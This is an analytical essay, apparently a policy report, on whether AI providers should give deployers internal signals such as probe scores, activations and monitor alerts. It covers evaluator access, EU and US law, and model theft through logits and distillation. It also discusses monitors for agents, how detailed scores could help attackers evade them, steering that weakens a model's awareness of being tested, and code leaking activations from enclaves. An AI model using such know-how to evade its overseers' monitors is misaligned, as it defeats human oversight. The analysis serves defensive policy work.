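These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. On December 4, EconoTimes'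 *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although the company will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic. Goodfire's findings may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders have less reason to treat them as an independent check.

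### Developers' objections

Developers' most serious objection to deeper access is that evaluators could leak or misuse what they learn. Charnock and colleagues accept that this risk grows with the depth of access, from leaks of architectural details to the recovery of parts of the model. An evaluator with a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another.

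They reply that other industries handle similar risks every day. A company can keep the parameters on its own servers, give evaluators accounts that expire, log what they do, limit them to the information they need and have them sign confidentiality agreements. For the most sensitive material, it can provide a room on its premises and escort visitors.

These measures make deliberate theft harder, but evaluators will still remember what they have learned. Apollo Research treats this knowledge as an advantage, arguing in its discussion of third-party work on training runs that outside groups can pool their expertise in detecting scheming (covert attempts by a model to subvert its developers) and apply it at several companies. But the experience such a group brings to one developer may include another developer's secrets. OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments includes conflict-of-interest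 disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could limit this problem.

Evaluations also take up staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard terms would shorten negotiations and that one staff member could be the evaluators' contact. They also argue that companies often agree to outside assessments that no law requires, so the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks. This is weak evidence for deeper access, because the companies chose the limits of those assessments themselves. An agreement can also be much narrower than the promise that preceded it, as the pilots at OpenAI show.

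Developers can also argue that their own staff understand their models best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that third-party assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Apollo Research agrees that developers know more about their own training runs, but argues that outsiders are valuable partly because other people can believe them. An independent group can examine sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, which gives the developer's claim some credibility without revealing the evidence.

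### Where paying customers come in

Customers appear in several of the proposals, but almost never as the people who would receive internal signals:

| Proposal or programme | Who gets access to internals | What it offers paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane | Outside researchers | Controlled use of the model, possibly with fine-tuning |
| Bucknall and Trager | Trusted researchers | Nothing specific |
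| Casper and colleagues | Auditors | Better audits |
| NNsight and NDIF | Researchers who use open-weight models | Nothing for closed models |
| Tinfoil and Pour Demain | Auditors, through agreed results | Better audits |
| Charnock and colleagues | Evaluators of dangerous capabilities | More reason to trust the results |
| Apollo Research and AVERI | Evaluators | Better tests before governments buy models |
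| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Selected organisations | Public reports |

Governments are a partial exception. Apollo Research and AVERI suggest that standard evaluations with deeper access could become part of how governments buy models for high-stakes work. A government could then demand, as a customer, evidence from a model's internals. But it would get an evaluation of the model, not a warning about what its own agent is doing. The payroll company has far less bargaining power, though a large group of companies might be able to demand something similar.

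Anthropic's 2024 Beta Steering API is a clearer exception, because it gave selected developers some control over a closed model's features. But Anthropic treated them much like researchers and limited them to experiments. Nobody appears to have proposed similar access for ordinary customers.

A reasonable explanation for the pattern is that evaluators want to know what a model could do in general, while deployers want to know what it is doing now with their data. An evaluator may need the full range of internals for a few weeks. The payroll company needs a narrow answer about each session for as long as it uses the agent, and it can't get that from an evaluator's pre-release report.

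Several of the arguments for evaluators' access apply to deployers as well. Casper and colleagues' point that prompts can't rule out a failure is at least as important for a company whose agent can change live records. Bucknall and Trager's principle of least access suggests giving the company much less than an evaluator. The company doesn't need gradients, unreleased versions or a model without safeguards. To decide whether to hold back a command, the company needs to know how likely it is that the agent has exceeded its task, and the provider can calculate that without sending out any activations. The worst risks that Charnock and colleagues describe come from kinds of access that a deployer wouldn't need.

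The argument from evaluation awareness applies only in part. If the agent can recognise a test, the company should discount its own test results, so it would benefit from a way to measure or suppress that recognition. During ordinary work, however, the company observes how the agent behaves with real clients and records. It wants a probe there to catch harmful behaviour as it happens, not to predict the agent's behaviour outside a test.

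Apollo Research and AVERI compare outside evaluators with the company's own. Applying the parity argument to deployers would instead mean comparing the monitoring of customers' agents with the monitoring of the provider's own agents. OpenAI falls short by that standard, because its own staff can investigate a flag in detail, while an API customer gets little more than a category. Parity in this sense would give customers results of similar quality, but not the probes themselves.

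The safeguards for evaluators' access are much harder to extend to customers. OpenAI can review every Transluce employee who joins the pilot, give each one a device and a desk, and end the arrangement after six weeks, but it can't do this for every company with an API key. Some customers may be competitors, and others may have signed up to attack the model. Confidentiality agreements also work best when few people know a secret, because leaks are easier to trace. With thousands of customers, a provider has to assume that anything it returns will reach someone who wants to copy the model or evade its monitors.

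A provider could offer detailed signals to a few vetted customers, such as hospitals or banks, on terms like those for evaluators. This would protect the provider's secrets but exclude most companies of the payroll firm's size. The provider could also give every customer only information that would be safe even if it became public. That would rule out raw activations but might allow verdicts and perhaps coarse scores.

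Evaluators could help with the second option by testing the monitor on customers' behalf. A group such as METR could measure how often the monitor behind OpenAI's alerts misses harmful actions and how often it stops harmless ones, and publish both rates. The payroll company could then decide how much to rely on the alerts without learning how the monitor works. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they are unlikely to produce these rates for the monitor its customers depend on.

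## Does any law entitle deployers to internal signals?

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main American laws on advanced AI give the payroll company a right to activations, probe scores or alerts based on them. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires companies that supply models for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the "technical access" their customers need. But this rule doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it doesn't specify whether access includes anything from inside the model.

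### Who owes what in the EU

The Act uses the word "provider" for two kinds of company. A model provider, such as OpenAI, develops a general-purpose model. A system provider builds an AI system, often on someone else's model, and sells it or uses it under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system. The payroll company wrote the software around its agent and runs the agent, so it is probably both a system provider and a deployer. If its engineers only used Codex as OpenAI sells it, the company would be only a deployer.

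Many of the rules cover only high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these systems include stand-alone AI for employment, education and credit assessment, and AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that repairs a payroll export is probably not high-risk, but one that assesses employees' performance to set their bonuses probably is.

The table also includes the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

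| Rule | Who has to provide something | Who receives it | What they receive | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XII | Model providers | Companies that build on the model | Documentation | August 2025 for new models |
| Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers | Instructions for use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 25(2) | Original provider of a system | A company that makes the system high-risk | Documentation, known failures, targeted technical access | December 2027 or August 2028 |
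| Article 25(4) | Suppliers of models and components | Providers of high-risk systems | Whatever their written agreement specifies | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Code of Practice, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Model providers that sign the Code | Evaluators | Activations, gradients and logits, "as appropriate" | Voluntary |

The EU had planned to apply its rules on high-risk AI systems from August 2, 2026. In July 2026, it postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because delays in technical standards and national supervision had made compliance harder than expected. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

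### Documents for companies that build on a model

Article 53 requires model providers to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, whether or not the system is high-risk. The documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and cover at least the items in Annex XII.

Those items include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, licence, input and output formats, architecture, number of parameters and training data. They all describe the model in general, so a provider could write the whole document before any customer sends a request.

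The list doesn't fit the payroll company's needs well. The number of parameters, which developers of closed models often keep secret, wouldn't help the company decide whether to trust an alert. The error rates of the provider's monitor would help, but the list doesn't include them. The company could argue that a good understanding of a model's limitations includes knowing how often its agents exceed their instructions and how often the monitor misses this. The provider could answer that the monitor is part of its service, not the model. It could also refuse on confidentiality grounds, because Article 53 protects trade secrets.

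These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Agence Europe reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* that older models have until 2027 to comply and that the Commission could impose penalties only from August 2026.

Article 53 exempts models with public weights and a free and open-source licence from its documentation requirements, unless they pose systemic risks, meaning risks specific to the most capable models. A customer of a smaller open-weight model may therefore have no right to documentation but still be able to record every activation.

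### Technical access for high-risk systems

Deployers of high-risk systems will be entitled to more information. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, and to supply instructions covering accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight and the handling of logs. Recital 72 explains these rules by citing the opacity of some AI systems and the need to help deployers fulfil their own obligations.

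One item in Article 13 comes close to covering internal signals. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If a system came with a probe whose score helped to explain a decision, the instructions would probably have to mention it. But this item only requires the provider to describe an ability the system already has, not to add a probe.

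A system provider that rents a closed model can't pass on signals that it doesn't receive. Article 25 requires the system provider and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply with the Act, based on "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The original wording mentioned components, which CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) interpreted as including models. The July 2026 amendments then added "AI model" to the text.

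If the payroll company used a closed model to assess employees' performance, it could argue that it can't ensure accuracy and human oversight without a warning when the model departs from its instructions. It could add that activation monitors have become the state of the art, since OpenAI runs them on its own agents. The model provider could reply that one company's practice isn't "generally acknowledged", and that the payroll company can run a text monitor that is nearly as accurate. The wording could support either position. The payroll company would have a stronger case for a monitor's verdict than for raw activations, because it is entitled only to what it needs to comply.

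It would also have to negotiate the terms. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may publish voluntary standard terms for such agreements. Article 25 expressly protects trade secrets in its paragraph on companies that take over a system, but not in the one on written agreements. The omission probably makes little difference, since a model provider can insist on confidentiality in the contract.

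Article 25 also mentions "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". This applies when a company makes an existing AI system high-risk by changing its purpose, for example by using a general assistant to screen job applicants. That company becomes the system provider, and the original provider has to help it comply. This access sounds more like what an evaluator gets than like a signal on every session. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying, for example in its terms of use, that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

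### Activations for evaluators

The Code of Practice is much more explicit. Appendix 3.4 commits companies to giving evaluation teams adequate access to the model. This includes, as appropriate, "model activations, gradients, logits", the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must consider the security risks of this access and protect against them.

Apollo Research describes this as a standard for in-house evaluators and asks for equal treatment of outsiders. Appendix 3.5 partly meets that request by committing companies to giving independent external evaluators adequate access under the same terms. But a company can do without external evaluators if its model is similar to one it has already found safe, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The words "as appropriate" also leave room for disagreement about whether a particular evaluation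 needs activations.

A deployer can't get activations by calling itself an evaluator. The Code's evaluations cover systemic risks, such as loss of control over a model or help with chemical weapons, not errors like one company's agent changing the wrong salaries. External evaluators need relevant expertise and experience of testing models. They must also be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, and a company whose product runs on the developer's model arguably depends on it operationally.

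Companies don't have to sign the Code. They may show that they comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### American laws and government contracts

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report on its intended uses, any restrictions and their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the law gives customers no separate right to these incident reports. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

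Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could give customers better grounds for trusting a developer's safety framework, but they wouldn't show the payroll company what its agent did on a particular afternoon.

The US government could demand more as a customer, but its purchasing policy has also relied on documents. A July 2025 executive order on purchases of language models required vendors to be transparent about ideological judgments built into their models. It directed agencies to accept system prompts, specifications and evaluations as evidence of this, and to avoid demanding weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. Apollo Research and AVERI propose evaluations for government purchases, and think two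 sections of the 2026 defence authorisation act offer a way to introduce them.

### How banks justify models they can't inspect

Banks have long had to justify their use of models bought from others. In the UK, under supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to satisfy themselves that purchased models meet the banks' own validation standards. It also expects them to validate their own use of these models and compare the results with actual outcomes.

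The Federal Reserve and another US banking regulator acknowledged in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, that a vendor might not let a bank see a model's code. They told banks to rely more in such cases on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and observing how the outputs change) and on benchmarking against other models or data. Both methods work with black-box access.

They work well for a model that predicts loan defaults, because a bank can compare thousands of predictions with what borrowers later did. An agent's rare failures are harder. If a failure has probability p in each session, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit for p:

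p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 sessions without a failure, a bank could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. To show that it is below one in 100,000, the bank would need about 300,000 sessions without a failure. At the payroll company's 400 sessions a day, that would take just over two years, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then. The calculation assumes that the bank would notice every failure.

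Researchers at Barclays have therefore looked at what happens inside models. Hariom Tatsat is a director in the bank's risk division, and Ariye Shater heads AI and machine learning there. The first *Beyond the Black Box* paper (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) applied interpretability methods to credit risk analysis, bias detection and hallucination control.

A follow-up with the same main title, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), monitors agents by reading the model's activations immediately before each action. One probe estimates whether the model is preparing to use a tool, and another rates the risk of the action as low, medium or high. The method uses sparse autoencoder features because a probe on raw activations depends on a direction that is hard to interpret. Interpretability would matter to a bank, whose staff may have to explain to a regulator why a monitor stopped a payment.

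The Barclays work uses open-weight models. A related post, *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, recommends them to businesses that want to monitor a model's internals. Mannix (2026) calls the bank's system a "research setup" in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, so the system isn't evidence that a bank already relies on activations to satisfy its regulators.

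To use such a monitor, a bank would need to show that the monitor improves on simpler checks. The bank's own software already distinguishes a payment from a balance enquiry, so a probe that rates payments as riskier adds little. The probe would be more useful if it could distinguish an ordinary payment from one caused by an attacker's hidden instructions.

### A duty to monitor, but only as instructed

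Article 26 will require deployers to monitor high-risk systems "on the basis of the instructions for use", so this duty doesn't cover activations if the instructions don't mention them. Deployers must also keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under their control, which excludes any probe scores that stay on a model provider's machines. Financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules fulfil the monitoring duty by following those rules, so the Act gives banks no new source of evidence.

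Deployers that have reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using it. A company that receives a serious alert might therefore have to suspend its system, while one that receives no alerts could lawfully continue until the damage showed up in its records. A company worried about interruptions therefore has a reason not to ask for better signals, although it would also have to deal with any damage it discovered late.

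System providers could narrow the gap by telling deployers, in the instructions they write, to subscribe to safety alerts and investigate each one. Following those instructions would then be part of the deployers' duty to monitor. The system provider would need a model provider that offers such alerts, and could ask for them in the written agreement that Article 25 requires.

The payroll company's coding agent probably isn't high-risk, in which case none of this would help. Article 26 wouldn't require the company to monitor the agent, and under these rules the company could demand only the documentation in Article 53 from the model provider. The company would still have to answer to its clients if the agent changed their employees' salaries.

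## Should providers expose internal signals to deployers, and in what form?

No law requires a provider to give the payroll company anything from inside its model, so the company would have to persuade the provider that sharing is worthwhile. The case for sharing depends largely on what the provider would hand over, because an alert reveals far less than a stream of raw activations.

### The case for telling deployers more

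A deployer has information about its business that a provider's monitor lacks. Suppose an agent reopens the February payroll to correct a rounding error. This might be routine at another company, but this one has already sent its February figures to the tax authority, and any change would contradict them. Its engineers know this, but it may not appear in the session.

Deployers also differ in what a mistake costs them. Let p be the probability that a command is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful command and F the cost of holding back a harmless one. Holding back a command is worthwhile when

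p > F / (F + M)

If a review costs the payroll company $15 of an engineer's time and a bad payroll run costs $5,000 to repair, the company should review any command with more than a 0.3% chance of being harmful. For a marketing agency whose reviews also cost $15 but whose mistakes cost $50, the threshold is 23%. A provider that sends both companies only a verdict has to choose one threshold for both.

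The provider also designs its monitor around its own policies. It loses little if a salary is wrong, and each alert is evidence that its product may have misbehaved, so it has a commercial reason to set the alert threshold high. Claude Fable 5's provider originally designed a hidden safeguard that would act on a customer's requests without telling the customer.

Customers could also act as a check on providers. Together they observe far more sessions than any evaluator, and they often learn later whether the agent's work was right. They could compare a monitor's scores with those outcomes and find failures that a few weeks of testing would miss.

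The case for exposing internal signals has become stronger as providers hide more of their models' reasoning. O'Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that users pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what their agents do, because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A probe score could restore some of that warning without revealing the reasoning.

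### The case for keeping signals inside

A customer that already has the full text of a session can, in principle, learn nothing more about it from the activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) states this formally. Let O be everything an observer can see, A the activations that a fixed model computes from O, and Y whether the session is harmful. Then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the information that the activations A add about Y for someone who already knows the text O. It is zero because O completely determines A, so any rule based on activations could in theory use the text instead. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that text monitors also perform nearly as well as activation monitors in practice, so a provider could reasonably tell customers to use a text monitor.

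The argument is weaker for a closed model because the customer's O lacks the full reasoning and any instructions the provider has added. The paper also says a probe can still be useful when it extracts the information with less data or compute.

A provider can withdraw an alert service that turns out to help attackers, but it can't take back activations it has already sent. The published models that Shevlane worried about have the same problem.

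Publishing signals could also make them less reliable. If customers compared models by their number of alerts, a provider might be tempted to train its model until the probes stopped raising them, whether or not the model behaved better. The provider would then lose a tool it needs to monitor its own agents. The temptation is weaker when only the provider's safety staff use a probe.

Providers are often better placed than deployers to respond to a warning, because they can recognise the same failure across many customers and retrain the model. A deployer can often do little except stop its agent. A provider that shares scores might also shift blame to the customer by arguing that it ignored a warning.

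The worries about theft mostly concern detailed outputs, which a deployer doesn't need. The pressure to silence probes is harder to avoid because it would arise even if customers received only alerts.

### Six ways to share a signal

| Design | Use to the payroll company | What it could leak | Cost to the provider | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alerts | A reason to stop and check | Very little | Low | Provider retests its monitor |
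| Scores from provider-built probes | Its own threshold, and a ranking of sessions | Little if coarse, more if detailed | Low | Company resets its threshold |
| Probes trained on the company's examples | Warnings about its own kind of problem | Little about the model | Moderate | Provider retrains, company retests |
| Approved steering directions | Possibly a more careful agent, but no warnings | How the model reacts to internal changes | High, mainly for testing | Provider rebuilds and retests every direction |
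| Company's code in a sealed environment | Almost any analysis | Depends on how much the code may return | High | Company adapts its code |
| Raw activations | Almost any analysis, if it can handle the data | The model's dimensions, its hidden reasoning and material for copying it | Very high | Company starts again |

Shevlane compares selective disclosure to a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. Verdict alerts, such as OpenAI's, work the same way. OpenAI describes the reason attached to each alert as "customer-safe". A provider could make such alerts much more useful by identifying the command that caused concern, which the customer already has in its logs.

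With scores, the company could set its own threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a method that doesn't treat the score as a probability. In its simplest form, the company collects the scores of m sessions that it has checked and found harmless, and raises an alarm only when a new session scores higher than all of them. If q is the chance that a new harmless session sets off the alarm, then

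P(q > ε) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵐ

With 299 harmless sessions, the company could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. To be equally confident that it is at most 0.1%, the company would need 2,995 sessions, or about eight days' worth at 400 a day. The method also works with coarse scores, but the alarm could never go off if a harmless session had reached the top of the scale. The method depends on later sessions resembling the earlier ones, and it doesn't limit how many harmful sessions the alarm misses.

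The company could also act directly on very high and very low scores and send the cases in between to its own text monitor. Kramár and colleagues built a similar system, in which only 8% of prompts needed the language model.

### Probes for the company's own problem

A provider-built probe may detect the wrong thing for the payroll company. The provider could instead train one on the company's own labelled examples, such as sessions in which an agent exceeded its task, and return its scores.

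Some evidence suggests that specialised probes find things a model doesn't report when asked. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested five models as reviewers of Python code. Probes trained to recognise security flaws were right 72% to 77% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 49% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. With 152 test samples, each figure is uncertain by seven or eight percentage points, much less than the gap between the probes and the answers. However, the samples resembled the probes' training data, so the probes might do worse on another company's code. The probes were also compared with a weak form of text monitoring, a simple yes-or-no question.

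*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that could run such probes on live traffic. A settings file specifies which activations to record, at which layers and tokens, and which probe receives them. The probe can run asynchronously or inline. An inline probe can end the request before the model produces another token, so it could stop a harmful command that an asynchronous monitor would catch too late.

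The operator can also choose what happens if an inline probe takes too long. A "fail-open" setting lets the request continue, while a "fail-closed" setting blocks it. The payroll company might want fail-open for searches of its source code and fail-closed for changes to live records. Khatri built the library for open-weight models, so a provider of a closed model would have to adapt it or write its own.

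Maintaining the probes would be harder than running them. The code-security researchers searched for the best layer and the best way to combine tokens for each model. A provider with 1,000 customers, three probes per customer and four model updates a year would have to repeat that work 12,000 times a year. It could automate the training, but each customer would still have to check that its new probes worked. The provider would also have to keep the customers' examples or ask for them again.

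### Approved steering directions

A provider could offer a few settings, such as "more cautious", each at several tested strengths. The customer would send only the setting's name and strength. A cautious setting might make the payroll company's agent more careful, but the company couldn't use it to check whether a particular command was safe.

The size of current models is not the main obstacle. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company steered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, while the model reasoned about code. Goodfire's engineers built the steering on software they had already written to record activations.

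Testing is a bigger problem. A provider offering twenty directions at five strengths would have 100 settings to check, and letting customers combine any two directions would add another 4,750. Offering only directions that seem to add caution would reduce the testing but not eliminate it, because Anthropic found that a moderate and a strong boost to the same feature can have opposite effects.

A setting that weakens the model's awareness of being tested might be more useful to a deployer, because prompts do this badly. The provider could allow it only in test environments, where the agent has no access to live records. But even there, the setting might make the model more willing to help with misuse, so the provider would probably have to vet the customers who use it.

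### Customer code in a sealed environment

In a version of Shevlane's uploaded-tool idea, the company could write its own analysis and run it next to the model in a secure enclave, which would keep each side's secrets from the other.

The provider would have to limit how much the code could return, because code that can read activations could also copy them out. Suppose an activation vector has 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, or 20,000 bytes. If the code may return one byte per command, and the company runs 400 sessions a day with 50 commands each, the code can return 20,000 bytes a day. Malicious code could then send out at most one uncompressed vector a day, for one token at one layer. If the limit were one byte per token, it could send out a vector every 20,000 tokens.

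A limit like this protects the model only if the provider can also stop people from opening many accounts. The provider might therefore offer sealed environments only to vetted customers. A bank with its own interpretability researchers could use one well, but a payroll company without such staff would get little more from it than from a custom probe.

### How much data raw activations would involve

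At the same 20,000 bytes per token, the total grows quickly. The table shows totals for the payroll company's 400 daily sessions, assuming an average of 100,000 tokens per session and a model with 50 layers.

| What the provider sends | Per token | Per million tokens | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-byte score | 1 byte | 1 MB | 40 MB |
| Activations from one layer | 20 KB | 20 GB | 800 GB |
| Activations from all 50 layers | 1 MB | 1 TB | 40 TB |

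Goodfire's experience suggests these figures are realistic. Its compressed activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking took up about 33 TB for 3 billion tokens, or 11 GB per million tokens.

The payroll company could receive 800 GB a day over a steady 74-megabit-per-second connection, which many businesses have. The transfer would be harder for the provider. If it processed a trillion tokens a day and sent every customer the activations from one layer, it would have to send 20 million GB a day.

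Recording activations also takes engineering work. Goodfire's software copies each activation to a spare area of the processor's memory so that the model can continue, then moves it to ordinary memory and finally to disk. The system handled 14,000 tokens per second on eight processors, but only for text that already existed. A live monitor would have to record activations while the model is writing, which is slower and which Goodfire chose not to do.

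The payroll company would still have to label examples, train probes and choose thresholds. A custom probe run by the provider would give the company most of the same benefit using one byte per token.

### What rich outputs revealed in 2024

Providers' worries about rich outputs come partly from experience. In its last step, a model multiplies its final activation vector g, which has h numbers, by a matrix W to produce the logits z for every token in the vocabulary:

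z = Wg

A model's width, or hidden dimension, h is usually much smaller than its vocabulary, so its logits can vary in at most h independent ways. If h were 2, for example, every set of logits would be a combination of any two sufficiently different sets. Someone with enough sets of logits can therefore work out h.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this property to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, apart from a mathematical transformation that the outputs can't reveal. It also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $200 and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI, which had approved the experiment, confirmed the results. A parallel study, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta,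 2024), estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096 for less than $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies in December 2023. By March 2024, Google and OpenAI had restricted requests that combined log-probabilities with logit bias, a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. This made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable. The researchers' 2024 post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, explains that the attack probably can't be extended to the whole model because a single non-linear step breaks it.

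The leak came from combining two features that customers had ordinary uses for, so a provider that adds probe scores should test them together with everything else its API returns. A coarse score per command contains far less information than a full set of logits. Raw activations would reveal the model's width immediately, because the width is the length of each vector.

### Copying and evasion

People can copy much of a model's ability without internal signals through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

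A model's exact reasoning is even more valuable than its answers to someone trying to copy the model. O'Shei reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* confirmed in September 2026 that people had already extracted hidden reasoning from APIs. Detailed scores could also help an attacker tune inputs to get past a monitor.

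Providers have since strengthened their defences. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that copiers collected 90% to 99% less data because of new methods.

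Giving customers raw activations could undo some of this protection, because the activations at each reasoning token carry information about the hidden reasoning. A verdict or a coarse score gives a copier almost nothing beyond the text they already receive. The more serious objection to scores is that they could help attackers evade detection. A provider could reduce that risk by returning only a few levels, scoring whole commands instead of tokens, and reserving more detailed scores for vetted customers. Each step also makes the scores less useful to honest customers, but the payroll company could still rank its sessions with four or five levels.

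### Private data in activations

Activation oracles learn to recover nearby words from a model's activations. A provider or customer that stores activations from payroll sessions should therefore protect them as carefully as the salary records. A provider's promise not to keep a customer's text would give the customer little protection if the provider kept the activations.

Exporting activations could also expose one customer's data to another. Serving software saves time by processing many requests together, and Goodfire describes how it joins tokens from unrelated texts into a single batch. The software must then match the activations to the right texts, and an error could expose part of one company's payroll to another customer. Khatri's library has to do the same matching for its probes, but a mistake there would produce a wrong score, which reveals much less than someone else's activations.

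Custom probes raise another privacy problem, because a company could train one to infer an employee's health or political views from messages to an assistant. Providers would need rules about what customers may detect, and would have to check the examples customers submit. If an enclave hid those examples from the provider, an independent body might have to check them instead.

Scores can be sensitive too. A high score for "attempted data theft" may lead a manager to suspect the engineer who gave the agent its task, even though most flags could be false if harmful sessions are rare. The payroll company could limit this risk by deleting old scores and restricting who can link them to named staff.

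### What a score measures

People can misread a probe's score even when the probe works as intended. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) examines probes that detect whether an agent has been exposed to a prompt injection. An agent can read a malicious comment and ignore it, so a high score doesn't show that an attacker has taken control. A company that mistook exposure for control might shut down an agent that had resisted the attack.

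The paper also has a way to test what such a probe responds to. The researchers propose an explanation, such as "the text contains a command", and measure how strongly the model itself believes this about each example. They then calculate

B = √(αγ)

α is the strength of the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the model's stated belief, from 0 to 1. The second factor, γ, measures how well that belief predicts actual exposure, from 0 (chance or worse) to 1 (perfect prediction). If α is 0.8 and the belief predicts exposure with an AUROC of 0.75, γ is 0.5 and B is about 0.63. If the belief predicts exposure no better than chance, B is 0 even if the belief closely matches the probe.

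A high B makes an explanation a good candidate but doesn't prove it, since another explanation may fit equally well. For the same reason, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* warns that a probe's accuracy on new examples is not evidence of hidden intent. So a provider that labels a score "deception" claims more than it has measured, unless it has separately tested that interpretation.

A provider could prevent many errors by sending each score with a description of the examples used to build the probe, the probe's error rates at several thresholds, and the model and probe versions. It could also express the score relative to the customer's traffic, for example as higher than 99.5% of the customer's last 10,000 sessions. Engineers would be less likely to mistake this ranking for a 99.5% chance of wrongdoing if the error rates appeared beside it.

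### Can a customer trust a reported signal?

A score is useful only if it comes from the model that wrote the reply. A provider might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or send requests to another version at busy times. A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so even an innocent substitution could make its scores meaningless.

Customers can't reliably tell from text whether a provider has substituted a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several detection methods on open-weight models. One substitute was a quantised version of the original model, with weights stored less precisely to save memory. Classifiers that tried to tell its text from the original's were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking the models to identify themselves revealed at most their family and developer, and a hidden instruction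 could often make them give another name. A statistical comparison of replies worked better on larger models, but not when the provider used the quantised version for only 20% of requests.

Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence where they were available. Finlayson and colleagues also found that a full set of output probabilities can identify the model that produced it and reveal some kinds of update. The 2024 restrictions therefore protected providers' secrets but made it harder for customers to check what they were getting. The payroll company also lacks a genuine copy of the model, which most of these tests need for comparison and only the provider has.

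Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, proposes using internal signals for this check. The protocol, called commit-and-open, has four steps:

1. While the model runs, the provider passes its activations at one layer through a public sparse autoencoder and records the 32 strongest features at each token.
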